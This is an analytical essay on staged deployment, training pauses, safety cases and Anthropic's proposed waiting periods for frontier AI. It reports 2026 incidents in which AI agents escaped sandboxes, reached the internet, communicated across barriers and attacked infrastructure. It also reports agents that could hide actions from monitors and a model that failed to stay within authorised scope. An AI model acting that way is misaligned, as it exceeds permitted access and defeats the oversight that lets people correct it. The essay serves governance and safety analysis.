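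A developer can keep more actions reversible by delaying them. The billing software could hold payments for a day and send no invoice until someone has reviewed the repair behind it. These delays make customers wait, so they are best kept for actions that nobody can undo. For everything else, the engineers can at least use a complete log to find out whom to warn.

### OpenAI's pauses of August and September 2026

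OpenAI stopped and restarted parts of its research several times during the summer and autumn of 2026, and one early restart went badly. During training runs in May and June, agents found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another, despite restrictions against both. On 4 July, agents' activity brought down a shared service. The security team removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and let internal cybersecurity evaluations resume. The rebuild happened to erase the agents' messages, but by 8 July agents in these evaluations had found new ways to communicate and get online. Over the following days, they broke into Hugging Face.

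OpenAI had repaired the damage without understanding its cause. One of its teams had noticed some of the same behaviour in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know its significance. A lockdown should therefore continue until somebody can explain the fault and show that the fix also works against new variations of it.

OpenAI was not monitoring these evaluations, but it believes its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the software and instructions from its public products could make the models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure.

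Once OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on 20 July, it paused runs in its research clusters where frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code and then considered each workload individually. Some resumed under new controls, while others needed changes first.

OpenAI raised a separate concern in early August, announcing in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, required the company to slow work on Astra until the right safeguards were in place, Axios reported on 7 August in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

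On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Engineers used the time to strengthen the research environments, attack them in tests and extend monitoring.

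After the two weeks, many Astra workloads stayed off until they met a stricter security standard, and OpenAI gave priority to those for safety and alignment research. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run also stayed on hold while smaller runs provided evidence about the models' behaviour and the new safeguards. This order was sensible because a small run can reveal a weak safeguard before a more capable model can exploit it.

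OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements, but held back some smaller experimental runs. On 1 September it published encouraging results for Astra. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, its earlier Sol model, without its usual safeguards, had tried to attack the surrounding security infrastructure 56% of the time, while Astra never did. If OpenAI ran 100 of these tests, Astra's result would be compatible with a true rate of about 3%. The large run was also meant to produce future versions of Astra, so even a perfect result for the current version is only indirect evidence about them.

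About three weeks after the restart, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, along with most of their internal use. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, gives the company's account of the recovery. Training and internal use resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to the passages quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause would therefore have begun on 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* says the model gained access on 2 September, which may be a misprint for the 20th.

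The main evidence for resuming came from tests in which OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across barriers meant to separate them. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors.

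Deliberate attacks are better evidence than a few weeks without incidents, but this conclusion does not rule out a hidden route that is difficult to exploit, or an easy one that the monitors can see. OpenAI also chose the attackers and judged the results itself. When a search finds many flaws, it is reasonable to expect that some remain.

One flaw OpenAI found was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they had not released a new version, so programs using the released version still had the flaw. An AI company can secure its own code and still depend on fixes that others have not yet released. This is a good argument for OpenAI's decision to bar live internet access from frontier training, because the ban removes many possible routes at once.

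### Anthropic's training pauses and delayed model

Anthropic also stopped some training in the summer of 2026. According to its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings where a model practises tasks) for several weeks.

Anthropic next delayed the start of pretraining, the first stage of building a new model, from November to January. Dario Amodei announced the delay on 30 November and said it would last at least six weeks. He described it as a proactive decision that was not prompted by a security incident, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

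Scripps News reported that Anthropic used the time to move technical staff to safety, security and alignment work, and to set up computing systems that better protect model weights. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The Straits Times reports that the company will extend the delay if Amodei is not satisfied with the progress by January.

A developer that waits before pretraining can secure its computers before they hold a more capable model. But the delay provides no evidence about how that model will behave, so the developer will still have to observe it later. The figure of 18,000 is also hard to interpret, because it could include thousands of minor software updates and only a few flaws that would have let someone steal the weights. To judge whether training should start, a reviewer would need to know how many serious flaws remain and how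 quickly new ones appear.

Tech Trenches, a technology blog, argues that outsiders cannot verify the delay because they never saw the original November date, will not see training begin, and have no say in when Anthropic's preparations are good enough, which Anthropic alone decides. The blog also points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in a stock-market filing on 26 October, which listed it among the risks to investors.

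The filing makes the November announcement less newsworthy but the delay more believable. The blog's author accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. The filing doesn't show whether the company used the time well. Anthropic could answer much of the criticism by giving an outside evaluator the planned start date, the conditions for starting and access to the records showing when training began.

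Observers also disagree about how much the delay hurt Anthropic. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches replies that the products Anthropic was selling arrived on schedule, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. Both can be right, since postponing the next model need not reduce income from the current ones.

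### What a safety case must show

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use safety cases to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and suggested that they could also inform decisions about internal use.

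In staged deployment, the argument has to be about the next permission. For the billing agent's writable skill library, it might consist of five claims:

1. A new skill cannot give the agent access that it lacks today, because a separate service that the agent cannot edit checks every credential. Security testers attacked this service and failed to get past it.
2. The engineers know why the agent gave itself database access on day 20, and their fix also stopped variations of the fault that they had not seen before.
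3. The repaired version completed 28,000 repairs without a serious fault, so its fault rate is probably below 1 in 9,300.
4. An engineer will approve each skill. In a trial, the reviewers caught 18 of 20 harmful skills that colleagues had planted.
5. If a harmful skill gets through, it can affect only one customer, payments will wait a day, and the engineers can restore the previous version within ten minutes.

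The clean run gives the most precise estimate but is the least useful for judging the new permission, because the agent made those repairs without being able to save skills. The trial with planted skills is more relevant but small. The reviewers caught 18 of 20, so their true success rate could plausibly be as low as 68%. The credential check and the limits on damage matter most, because they should still work if the agent behaves worse than before.

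A good safety case also states what would prove it wrong. For example, if the credential service went down and the agent could still open the database, the first claim would be false and the engineers would have to withdraw the permission. Without such conditions, the document could easily become a list of reassuring facts, especially if its writers want to launch the product. Somebody who gains nothing from the launch should read it and look for ways the agent could cause serious harm even if every claim were true.

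OpenAI took up the idea during its September pause. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new levels of capability add complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

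Under OpenAI's guidelines, a developer would avoid rewarding models for cheating, monitor training live and have a system that can pause a run automatically. The developer would also track how often a model recognises tests and set levels at which training must stop. It would test the containment with checkpoints from the training run itself, after checking that this is safe. This is useful because a sandbox that contained an older model may not contain its successor. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer would need a further argument for letting its employees use the model.

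### Enable, extend, restrict or roll back

Enabling the change is reasonable if the observation period met its thresholds and the safety case holds for the new permission as well as the old version. If the only problem is too little evidence, it is better to extend the observation period. OpenAI did something similar in August when it kept its largest run on hold and gathered evidence from smaller ones.

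Restricting a system makes sense when it is useful but most of its risk comes from one kind of work or from large-scale use. OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but limit its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers at first. It had also restored only limited internal access to its long-running research model after the problems described earlier.

The billing agent's maker could enable the skill library for one of its 40 customers. Suppose the library raised the rate of serious faults to 1 in 930 repairs, ten times the old bound. The maker would expect about 30 serious faults in 14 days across all customers, but only 0.75 with one customer. The smaller trial would protect customers but provide less evidence, since it would have about a 47% chance of showing no serious faults. The maker would then have to run it for longer before adding more customers.

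A rollback is the right choice if the current version is worse than the one before, or if nobody can explain a serious fault. The engineers should also decide in advance what to do if the observation period ends with incomplete evidence. Otherwise, they may let a launch date determine the decision. The safest default is to keep the current restrictions.

Many people should be able to stop a system but only a few should be able to restart it, because an unnecessary stop usually wastes some hours of work, whereas OpenAI's early restart in July led to a break-in at another company. Soni's runtime similarly tightens its own policy automatically but lets only a person loosen it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began writing clearer rules on when staff must raise concerns, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve restarting it.

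OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model advances from research to internal deployment and from there to outside users. The company says that its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but "may" leaves it unclear which decisions must go that far. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, found that Anthropic referred high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, while Google DeepMind relied on internal safety councils. In each case, the company's own governance bodies decided without needing an outside regulator's approval.

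### A refusal and a revised commitment

OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which cited The Wall Street Journal. In November OpenAI named Astra as an example of a model held back for more safety work.

Four weeks before the news of the refusal, OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model yet and praised its respect for authorised scope. The two models may have faced different tests, but the case is still a good argument against approving a new version because its predecessor was approved. Withholding a model from customers does not by itself stop a company from using it to help build the next one, so a developer has to decide separately whether to allow that use.

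Companies can also change the conditions under which they would stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that leading labs' policies required them to halt development if their protections were inadequate, but also allowed later revisions. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, it revised its policy so that it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

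There is a reasonable case for revising such commitments. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) compared them to early versions of a product, which companies should try out and improve as they learn more. He suggested that critics focus less on the commitments' lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise them and whether they resolve important open questions. Anthropic could also point out that stopping alone would achieve little. In August, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for tools to coordinate pacing between labs and countries, which is another answer to that problem.

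But Anthropic's revision changed the criteria for a pause, not just a detail that experience had shown to be wrong. A pause used to depend on whether the safeguards were good enough, and now it also depends on how far ahead Anthropic is, which no observation of the model can establish. Two equally dangerous models could therefore lead to different decisions because a competitor had recently made progress.

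Despite the change, Anthropic delayed pretraining later in the year. Amodei wrote in November that the company would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. But both the delay and that promise depend heavily on the judgement of Anthropic's leaders, so outsiders have less to hold them to.

A developer running staged deployment should be free to improve its criteria between observation periods. It should not loosen a criterion for a version already under observation, because the temptation to do so is strongest then. When it changes the criteria, it should publish the old and new ones together and report whether the last version would have passed under each.

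### What embedded outside evaluators can check

Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work temporarily inside a company with some of the access employees have. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each tried this with one researcher at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The researchers could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI escorted them on site and provided devices they could not take away, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

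In three weeks, the evaluators found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents to bypass security restrictions and act with all of a user's permissions. An outsider reading a safety case would probably never have found these faults. Evaluators with this kind of access can check whether monitors cover the systems they are supposed to. With the right records, they could also check whether a company had paused a training run and when it resumed.

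The evaluators' findings applied to OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and the company was already expanding the system during their visit. OpenAI later told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches. A company that wants credit for its fixes should therefore invite the evaluators back to attack the new version.

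OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators published only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from that summary, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose any removals. The summary appeared on 22 October, three weeks after training had resumed, so nobody outside could have used it to judge the restart beforehand.

Evaluators faced similar limits at Anthropic. METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October, and Tech Trenches reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the labs' willingness to let evaluators in but argues that the labs have not provided the full "employee-like access" they promised. He attributes this partly to their need to protect their intellectual property.

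The companies have good reason to be cautious, since an evaluator could take valuable research to a rival. This justifies removing technical secrets from a report, but it is a much weaker reason for hiding how much was removed. Evaluators should at least be free to say whether they saw enough evidence to reach a conclusion, whether they verified the fixes, and whether the company restarted before they had finished. They could do this without revealing how any model works.

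## Anthropic's 14-day waiting period and the proposed 60 to 90 days

Dario Amodei announced Anthropic's 14-day waiting period in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, his essay of 30 November 2026. The waiting period applies to every new frontier model, even if nobody has found anything wrong with it. By contrast, OpenAI paused training in 2026 because its agents had broken rules or because it suspected a model had dangerous abilities.

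Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Mynavi News, a Japanese outlet, reports that the 14 days start when training ends. During the wait, staff may use the model for safety and security research once Anthropic has confirmed that it is safe to use internally. Amodei called the rule an experiment, and The Straits Times reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

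This rule is hard to apply in some cases. A new model that is no more capable than the last one but costs a tenth as much to run might not "advance the frontier", but a lab could run ten times as many copies of it, which might speed up research more than a slightly more capable model would. Labs also save checkpoints during training, and a good one could be useful for research before the 14 days begin. Since Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, someone also has to decide whether repairing the software that prepares training data counts as capability research.

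### The longer wait Amodei wants in law

Amodei wants Congress to impose a longer wait on all frontier developers. The mathematician Olle Häggström quotes the proposal in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to enhance future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

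Amodei bases this proposal on the view that recursive self-improvement is a spectrum. At one end, AI companies have for years used models to speed up the calculations on their chips and to write code that filters training data. At the other end is full recursive self-improvement, which he thinks would be dangerous for any company to attempt. He thinks a law needs a principled way to draw a line somewhere between the two.

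During the waiting period, a new model could not do research that made its successors more capable. Afterward, it could do almost any kind of research. A regulator wouldn't have to list which kinds of automated research are harmless, and such a list would quickly go out of date. But the waiting period wouldn't prevent full recursive self-improvement, because a lab could wait 90 days and then let the model build its successor with no human involvement, unless another rule forbade it.

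The wait is one of five parts of the law Amodei outlines. Developers would also have to assess the risks of a frontier model before training it or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed third parties would test the model. Embedded evaluators would work inside the companies, and authorities could block a model that did not meet the safety standards for its level of ability. Together these measures would come closer to staged deployment than the 14-day rule alone, because someone would have to examine the model, and a bad result could stop it from going further.

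On the same day, Lotz reports, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed evolving limits on how smart superintelligence can become, along with shared safety standards. A cap on ability would stop all developers at the same point, while a waiting period would let them continue indefinitely but slow the fast ones. A cap would also require an agreed way to measure intelligence, which is harder to establish than the number of days a developer has waited.

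### METR's estimate of the speed-up

The most specific evidence for urgency comes from METR's November report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, a year's worth of earlier progress takes a little over six months, with a range of just over four to eight months across the interval.

The Straits Times attributes the faster improvement to help from AI. A lab can also speed up by buying more computing power, hiring more researchers or finding a better training method, so a comparison with an earlier period alone doesn't show how much AI contributed. Anthropic's redactions make it hard for outsiders to separate these causes.

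A precise figure for AI's contribution would not be enough to determine how much a waiting period would achieve, because it would include help from every model that Anthropic's researchers use, while a wait takes away only the newest one. If most of the help comes from models that are several months old, a 14-day wait will have little effect on the researchers' work.

A single ratio also can't show that a loop is speeding up. AI help might double the pace of research once, with no further increase. In a self-reinforcing loop, the pace would rise again with each new model, so METR would have to repeat the measurement over several generations of models to tell the difference. The estimate is a good reason to take a precaution with few drawbacks now, before anyone has that longer series of measurements, but it is weaker support for any particular length of wait.

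### How much a wait would slow the loop

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running out of control.

Suppose a lab needs g days to build each generation of model, and that it cannot start on the next generation until it may use the latest model. If the wait is w days, the number of generations in a year is

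365 / (g + w)

The table below is an illustration with invented building times, and neither row is a forecast.

| Time to build one generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 a year | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 7 days | 52 a year | 17 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

A fixed 14-day wait slows development proportionally more when each generation takes less time to build. It reduces the number of generations a lab can complete in a year by about 13% if each takes 90 days to build, and by two-thirds if each takes 7 days. Even if building took no time, a lab could complete only about 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait, six with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait.

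The effect is clearer if each model builds its successor in half the time it took to build the model itself. The first generation takes 90 days, the next 45, then 22.5 and so on. Without a wait, ten generations take 180 days, and the last few arrive within hours of each other. With a wait between generations, all ten take 306 days at 14 days each, 720 at 60 days and 990 at 90 days. Even the shortest wait would give people 14 days between the last two models instead of a few hours.

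This is a good argument for adopting a waiting period before automated research becomes very fast. But it only holds if work on the next generation stops during the wait, which Anthropic's rule does not require. Researchers can continue that work, and so can every model that has already completed its 14 days.

Suppose that the newest model makes research r times as fast as the one before. A lab that keeps working with the older model during the wait loses only

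w × (1 − 1/r)

days of progress. If the new model speeds up research by 20%, a 14-day wait costs the lab 2.3 days and a 90-day wait costs 15. If the new model doubles the speed, the costs are 7 and 45 days. So the wait is nearly free when a new model is a small improvement and expensive when it is a large one. That is a sensible way for a safeguard to work, since a large improvement is also when old safety evidence is least useful.

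A lab with a very fast loop could partly avoid the limits in the table. Take the lab that builds a generation every 7 days, and suppose that each new model speeds up research by 20% but is also 20% harder to improve on. Those two effects cancel out as long as the lab always uses its newest model. If a 90-day wait forces it to keep using one older model, the next generation takes 8.4 days, the one after that 10.1, and so on. The lab could still finish six generations with the older model before the wait ended, compared with 12 without a wait. The law would usefully halve the pace, but a legislator relying on the formula would have expected less than one generation in that time.

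A lab could also respond to a limit on the number of generations by making a larger improvement in each one. It might spend the waiting time collecting data and testing methods, then train a model that improves on its predecessor by twice as much. People would have longer to study each model but would have to cope with a larger change.

A waiting period guarantees that every model working on capability research has existed for at least w days, so people have at least that long to study a model before it can affect its successors. How much safer this makes the process depends on how they use the time.

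### What people could do in 14 days

Häggström thinks 14 days is hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and understood Amodei to be proposing a slowdown to about 50. After reading the new essay, he revised the proposed speed to 85, whereas he believes the driver should stop.

He assumes that, once recursive self-improvement takes off, Anthropic will lose the ability to stop its AI after six more generations of Claude, and that nothing progresses during a wait. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that point by 84 days, and the proposed law would delay it by 360 to 540 days. If older models kept working at half the speed of the newest, the delays would be half as long, or 42 days for Anthropic's rule and 180 to 270 for the law.

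Häggström acknowledges that Amodei wants the longer wait but criticises him for not adopting it without a guarantee that competitors will do the same. He argues that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do. He would prefer Anthropic to stop unilaterally and raise awareness of the danger.

Amodei considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology and believes that developers can make it safe. He also says that other companies copy Anthropic's responsible practices to compete for staff and customers, and that this works better when Anthropic is in the lead. He calls this the "Race to the Top", and it gives him a strategic reason to avoid falling behind. A 60-day wait with 90-day generations could slow the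 company by up to 40% while its rivals continued at full speed.

Amodei weakens that reasoning by also saying that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz likewise argues that a company can set a good example from second place. He adds that Anthropic's approach encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. If he is right, Anthropic could wait longer than 14 days without losing most of its influence.

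Häggström and Amodei disagree mainly about whether further development is acceptable at all, and no waiting period would resolve that. If development continues, specialists could use 14 days to run longer sessions than Anthropic's one-day review of Mythos Preview allowed, investigate odd results and repeat tests after a small fix. OpenAI recovered from its September incident in 11 days, so 14 may also be enough for an urgent repair if a company moves staff to it.

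Fourteen days is probably not long enough to discover a subtle fault, retrain the model and observe the retrained version. A wait of 60 to 90 days would leave time for all three. OpenAI needed several weeks of limited use to gain some confidence in the safeguards for its long-running model. Neither waiting period is enough to prove that a fault is rare, since that depends on how much work people give the model.

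The exemption for safety research helps with this, because it gives the model real work to do during the wait. If alignment researchers run long coding sessions with it every day, they may find faults that a short test would miss. Some of that work should resemble the capability research that will follow, with similar tools and similarly long tasks. Otherwise, nobody will have observed the model doing that kind of work before the wait ends.

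The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports the waiting period but wants the model to be in public use during it. Under his amendment, a model would have to be in public use for at least 90 days before its developer could use it to build a successor. He thinks this would help developers improve alignment step by step if the rule applied to the whole industry.

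The LessWrong post *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) summarises the argument that a developer should release a model publicly before using it for recursive self-improvement. Public release carries risks, such as users getting round the model's safeguards and doing harm with it, but recursive self-improvement carries greater ones. On this argument, a developer that isn't confident enough to release a model shouldn't use it to build a successor.

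The amendment would produce much more varied evidence than two weeks of safety research by the model's own developers. However, the risks of public release and internal use differ in kind as well as size. A model might be dangerous to release because it can help a stranger make a biological weapon, yet pose little danger when a few trusted researchers use it in a closed system. Another might be harmless in public but good at hiding flaws in training code, and passing the public test would be little evidence about that risk. Patel's rule could also lead a developer to release a model early just to start the clock. A better version might accept either public use or an equally large and varied trial that outsiders supervise and the developer pays for.

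### Deciding which research is exempt

Anthropic's rule is not simple to follow because safety research often makes models more capable too. Anthropic's agents, for example, studied how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. A good answer would help people control advanced AI and also help a company train more capable models on tasks that people can't grade.

Some of Anthropic's current projects raise the same difficulty. Mynavi News reports that the company is revising its reinforcement learning environments and pretraining data to improve alignment, but better environments and cleaner data can also make models more capable. As a security measure, Anthropic is replacing outside software with its own where it can, and Claude has sped up that work. If a new model rewrites the company's internal tools during the waiting period, that security work may also make every researcher more productive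 afterwards.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research. A team that wants to use the new model immediately has a reason to describe its project as safety research, and that description may be true.

Removing the exemption would be a bad solution, because researchers would lose access to the model just when they most need to study it. A ban on the new model might also leave defenders with weaker tools for finding security flaws. Controlling where the results go would be better. Anthropic could list the permitted projects before training ends and keep the new model's code and data out of the next model's training until the wait is over. A security patch that could not wait would need separate approval and an entry in a public or audited log.

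This would delay some useful safety work by two weeks, or by up to three months under the proposed law. It also wouldn't stop a researcher from remembering a better training method that the model suggested in a safety project and trying it elsewhere. But rules about code and data would prevent the large-scale uses, which are the most likely to speed up a loop.

### Checking that a company has waited

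Tech Trenches compares the 14-day rule to the written instructions that programmers give coding agents. The blog's author uses such agents every day, and one of them ignored a rule in capital letters and twice sent code to a shared repository. He concludes that a written rule is only a request, unlike a control built into the software, which can enforce itself. He sees Anthropic's waiting period as a written rule for a whole company, and says nobody outside can see whether staff follow it.

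Anthropic could enforce much of the waiting period through access controls. It could store a new model's weights where only named safety teams have access, and issue credentials to other teams on day 15. Some of the equipment already exists, since Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has started to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive training and internal use. An embedded evaluator could then check when training ended, who had access and which projects used the model. The evaluator would also need to see where the next model's training data came from.

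Such checks would catch a team that openly used the model too early, but a company could still satisfy the rule in ways that defeat its purpose. It might declare training finished while still preparing the model for use, so that the 14 days passed before anyone would have used the model anyway. It might release ten small updates, none "significantly" more capable than the last. Or it might use an almost finished checkpoint for research and argue that the rule applies only to finished models.

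The law could deal with the first of these by starting the waiting period when safety researchers first get full access, so that they always have time to work during it. For the second, it could require comparing each version with the last one that completed a full wait, as engineers can do when small changes to an agent add up. It could deal with the third by defining "model" to include any checkpoint that people use for research.

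Mowshowitz worries more generally that companies can game safety rules. He writes that Anthropic already has one safety framework for compliance with California's SB 53 and another that reflects its actual policy. He fears that less committed companies could satisfy a requirement for risk assessments without learning anything from them. A waiting period is harder to fake because an inspector can compare dates and access records, while a risk assessment can be long and accurate but still leave out the important question. But confirming that a company waited doesn't show that it did anything useful in that time, so the law would need to require both a waiting period and a risk assessment.

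### Rivals and China

If only one company waits, its competitors gain time. Freedom Bunker points out that Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November 2026. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". He might have meant anything from faster coding to something much closer to a full self-improvement loop, but the remark shows why Anthropic's restraint cannot limit the industry as a whole.

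A law would solve most of this problem among American rivals by making them all wait, but it could not bind Chinese developers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is about six to seven months behind, which gives a rough way to gauge how long the lead would last under each waiting period.

Assume that generations take 90 days, that all American capability research stops during the wait and that Chinese labs continue at their present speed.

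| Length of wait | Progress the US loses in a year | Time until a lead of 6.5 months is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.6 months | about 4 years |
| 60 days | 4.8 months | about 16 months |
| 90 days | 6 months | about 13 months |

The assumptions make these figures pessimistic for the United States. Older American models would keep working during the wait, as the earlier calculation showed. ChinaTalk also argues that Chinese progress would slow, because Chinese labs benefit greatly from following closely. They can train on the output of American models, adopt methods that others have proved and buy similar training environments more cheaply. Some benefit from espionage or smuggled chips. ChinaTalk estimates that if Chinese labs could not follow, China would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice the present gap.

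ChinaTalk considers two ways of slowing down. If labs kept building models at the same speed but released them later, Chinese developers would have less to copy, and the American lead would probably hold or grow. If the government restricted computing power or automated research, the United States would lose part of its lead but probably not all of it. A waiting period restricts automated research, so it would have the second effect. The loss might still be tolerable, partly because each step in ability requires several times as much computing power as the last, so a lab that gives up a large share of its computing power loses less ground than one might expect.

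The weakness in this reply is its assumption that China will keep following American methods. A Chinese lab that built its own fast loop would no longer depend on them, and a 90-day wait in the United States could then reduce the American lead by much more than the estimate suggests. The length of the wait should therefore be reviewed as the gap changes. Amodei's proposal lets an agency lengthen the period, though it would be sensible to let the agency shorten it as well.

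Amodei also wants the United States to seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls on chips. Mowshowitz agrees that there are other ways to restrain Chinese development, and thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does. He notes that Amodei supports the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. If export controls keep Chinese labs short of chips, American labs can wait longer with less risk of falling behind.

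This makes Patel's amendment look less attractive. If developers had to release a model before using it to build the next one, Chinese labs would have at least 90 days to learn from it while its makers could not use it for capability research. Chinese labs would not have that opportunity if developers kept the model private during the wait.

### The power of the agency that sets the wait

An agency that can lengthen the waiting period has considerable control over private research. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. Freedom Bunker reports his complaint that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. Le Pogam also expects that rules written for companies with large legal teams would let those companies shape the rules and keep out newcomers.

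Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, claims that the proposed system would depend on evaluators with financial or personal ties to Anthropic and its founders, and that Amodei wants regulation that would let his company control the industry. Such ties are worth investigating, because an evaluator with a stake in one lab should not judge its rivals. Government testers, public disclosure of funding and a ban on evaluators auditing companies they are closely connected to would address most of the concern.

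However, the accusation of self-interest does not fit the waiting period well. The rule would most burden whichever company had the most capable new model, while companies catching up could follow methods the leader had already shown to work. It would not apply to a small start-up without a frontier model. The other parts of the law, such as audits and risk assessments, are more likely to favour companies that can afford large compliance departments.

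Le Pogam's worry about official power is harder to answer. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* describes a strong check on that power in an earlier bill that Anthropic supported. The government could block a model's release only if the model risked causing a billion dollars in damage or killing or injuring more than 50 people. An independent evaluator would report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department would take its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide. No other federal agency could order a company to stop a release.

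The waiting period would work differently because it would apply automatically, without anyone first having to show that a model was dangerous. That is reasonable for a fixed period of 60 or 90 days, which is meant to give people time to find out whether the model is dangerous. It is harder to justify for an extension, because if an agency could add another 90 days as often as it liked, it could ban a model from capability research without ever presenting evidence to a court.

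Congress could let the agency extend the wait once if it gave specific reasons, and require a judge's approval for any further extension. The judge would need access to confidential evidence and would have to rule quickly so that the court case didn't prolong the wait. Congress would also have to fund enough technical staff to examine each model in time. If the law ended the wait automatically unless the agency acted, an agency with too few experts would let models through without properly examining them.

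## How labs' staged release to users compares

A waiting period restricts a lab's own research with a new model but not its sales. Staged release usually restricts outside users instead. The lab watches what one group does with the model before giving a wider group access, while its own researchers keep using it.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of its four versions. The company feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or fill social media with abuse. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019), this was the first known case of a major research organisation keeping AI work secret on safety grounds.

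OpenAI published the other three sizes over the next nine months. Parameters are the model's weights. The credibility scores come from a Cornell University survey.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility of its text, out of 10 | Other developments |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – | OpenAI withheld the three larger sizes |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 | OpenAI also published sample text from all four sizes to help researchers detect it |
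| August | 774 million | 6.72 | OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 | Other developers had released larger models |

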